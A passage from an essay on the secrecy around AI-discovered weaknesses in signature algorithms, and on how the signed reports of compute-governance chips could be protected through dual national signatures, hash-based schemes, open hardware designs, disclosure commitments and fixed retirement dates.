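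The case for silence is that attackers can use a published method immediately, while defenders need months to replace what it breaks. For the same reason, researchers gave Infineon eight months' notice of the flaw in its RSA keys in 2017. Even the name of an algorithm can help attackers, who then know that a flaw exists and where to look. The two companies have restricted access to their findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide "who sees what when".

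Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, objects that the silence has led to panic, and that panic leads to rushed upgrades, which cost more and can take important systems down. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, also describes a lack of information, in which rumours spread that banks were days from disaster. As Soghoian understands it, cryptographers who could calm people down have promised to say nothing. NIST's statement of 3 December did not help, since its one reassuring sentence seems to concern the published lattice work. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that mixed messages left even experts unable to judge how serious the threat was.

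The NSA is considering rules that would give it a first look at important AI code-breaking results and require security clearances for sensitive work, according to a Reuters report published by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Reuters' sources say that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have already paused such research at the agency's request. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding. One source mentioned estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind American ones. If that gap holds for code-breaking, secrecy would give defenders about three months, less than the five months Estonia needed to renew its identity cards.

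Secrecy about the method is easier to defend than secrecy about the algorithm. A rival's intelligence service can read the NSA's list as closely as Valsorda did, so withholding the algorithm's name mainly hides it from ordinary operators. Nobody can fix a signature check in a chip's read-only memory, so the usual justification for silence, that it lasts only until the systems are fixed, applies poorly to chips.

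### Who would learn first

An agreement on AI chips would put companies like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google under inspection, because they run or rent some of the largest clusters. They also have the models that find these weaknesses. In the December 2026 case, two of those companies knew first, then their own government, then a close ally. A Chinese inspector would have found out with the public on 2 December, without being told which algorithm was affected. Anthropic's research had been on hold since October, according to one of Reuters' sources, so the head start may have been a month or more. During that time, someone with a practical break could have faked any number of chips.

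Nothing suggests that anyone did this, or that the discoveries would have made it possible, but an inspector could not rule it out. The discoverers also won't say when they made their discoveries, so an archive keeper cannot tell which reports have timestamps old enough to trust.

The problem is symmetrical. A Chinese laboratory might find the next weakness, and its government would have the same reasons to keep quiet.

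### One signature from each side

The most direct remedy is for each side to choose a signature scheme and for both to accept only reports signed with both schemes. A state that had secretly broken its rival's scheme would still need to break its own to forge a report. A state caught in a violation would also find it harder to disown the reports, because it would have to claim that somebody had broken the algorithm it chose.

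The arithmetic favours requiring both signatures only if they don't fail together, and two national schemes can be mathematically very close.

| Pair required | A weakness planted in one standard | An attack on elliptic curves in general | An attack on structured lattices |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA and SM2 | One holds | Both fail | Both hold |
| ML-DSA and SM2 | One holds | ML-DSA holds | SM2 holds |
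| ML-DSA and a Chinese structured-lattice scheme | One holds | Both hold | Both may fail |
| ML-DSA and SLH-DSA | One holds | Both hold | SLH-DSA holds |

The two countries could use ECDSA and SM2 as a pair today, but it would protect against little besides planted constants. If Valsorda's guess about 256-bit curves is right, SM2 would probably be affected too. The third pair is a real possibility, because a lattice scheme closely related to ML-DSA's predecessor was among the winners of a Chinese competition in 2020.

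Aarne and Petrie extend the idea to hardware. Everything would pass through two security processors built to the same specification, one from each bloc, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. They suggest this might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5 per cent of the chip's cost to 10 per cent. Countries outside both blocs could trust the result as long as the blocs did not collude. Signatures complicate the comparison because ML-DSA normally adds fresh randomness, so two uncompromised processors would produce different signatures on the same report. It would be better to compare the claims in the reports and let each processor sign with its own bloc's scheme. The processors would still need an enclosure that both blocs trust, or one enclosure inside another.

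A state that gains from delay can stall this remedy by not naming its signature scheme. China could reasonably say that it is waiting for its own post-quantum standard, and the chips would sign with SM2 until then.

### Fewer assumptions and open designs

A hash-based signature could fill that gap, because the two sides would have to agree only on a hash function. The NSA designed SHA-256, but 64 of its constants are derived from the cube roots of the first 64 prime numbers, so anyone can recompute them, unlike the *Q* in Dual_EC_DRBG. If the states still disagreed, they could require two hash-based signatures, one built on SHA-256 and one on SM3. SM3 closely resembles SHA-256, though, so SHA-3, which has a different structure, would be a better partner for SM3.

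This is probably the strongest of the remedies against a secret break, because it leaves the fewest places where one could exist. It can't rule out a secret attack on the hash function, and it doesn't protect against stolen keys or faulty circuits. It also can't help a chip whose boot code checks only ECDSA.

Open designs deal with some of those faults. Aarne and Petrie propose that experts from all sides review an existing open design such as Caliptra or OpenTitan, with a written justification for every choice, or design a new one together if there is too much suspicion. A demand for justification would have caught Dual_EC_DRBG, whose unexplained *Q* was visible from the start. But publication alone did not get it removed, and it stayed in the standard for six years after Shumow and Ferguson's talk. Review is also bad at catching flaws in mathematics that looks sound. HAWK had no suspicious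 constants, and its expert reviewers missed the flaw. A state that wants to keep the old system can also keep delaying its replacement by asking for another round of review.

### A duty to disclose

CIRG urges AI laboratories to tell cryptographers which attacks they tried, which systems withstood them and how much effort they spent. Reports of failed attacks would be valuable to an agreement because they are the nearest thing to evidence that a scheme is sound. States could also require each other and their companies to report any weakness in the agreed algorithms within a fixed number of days.

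Such a duty would conflict with the NSA's proposed first look. A company that had to show its findings to one government first, and perhaps to classify them, could not promise to tell another. If the agreement used ECDSA, a government would also have good reason to hesitate, because warning its rival about the chips would reveal the same weakness in banks and websites that the government had not yet repaired. The conflict is milder for a scheme that few other systems depend on, which is another reason to prefer hash-based signatures.

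There is a way to record a discovery without revealing it. On the day of the discovery, the company publishes

*c* = H(random number ‖ description of the weakness),

and releases the random number and the description once it is safe to do so. Everyone can then confirm that the description existed on that day. If each laboratory published one such value every day, mostly for empty descriptions, the value itself would give nothing away. This would tell archives which reports to doubt. It would not have told the inspector anything in time, and a state that intended to exploit a weakness would simply publish an empty description. A disclosure duty binds those who mean to keep it. A party that would rather wait can also say that it is still checking, and sometimes that will be true, since an AI-generated attack can take weeks to verify.

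### Triggers for retirement

The parties could agree in advance on events that oblige verifiers to stop accepting an algorithm. The best triggers are ones anybody can check with a short calculation, because they leave a state that prefers delay with little to dispute. For elliptic curves, the parties could hash a public sentence and use the result as the first coordinate of a point, trying again until the point lies on the curve. That point is a valid public key, but nobody knows the private key. On a 160-bit curve, the best general method needs about 2^80 steps to find it, around 131,000 times as many as the first SHA-1 collision took. If anyone published the private key, they would almost certainly have a better method or a quantum computer, and the parties would retire 256-bit curves before the attack reached them.

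The attack on HAWK would have set off a trigger like this, because it recovers keys at the test size, even though the real sizes remain out of reach. The quantum attack on lattices that Yilei Chen announced in 2024 was wrong, and it rightly would not have done so. November's result on structured lattices is correct, but it would not have set off the trigger either, because it is far too slow to demonstrate. A trigger that accepted theoretical results would go off earlier, but it would rely on experts, whose judgment a reluctant state could dispute.

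None of these tests can detect a secret break, because the person with the private key has to come forward. A bounty of $12,288, tripled for charity, settled the question of the NSA's seeds. A prize might persuade a student or a company to come forward, but not an intelligence service that could use the same discovery to forge a rival's reports.

If the parties set a fixed retirement date for an algorithm, they can retire it without evidence that it has been broken and without any state admitting to breaking it. If they agree at the start that verifiers will refuse ECDSA from 2032, a state that secretly breaks it in 2029 has three years to use the break instead of six, and an owner who wants to delay retirement has no evidence to dispute. However, a sound algorithm may be retired early, along with the chips that support no other.
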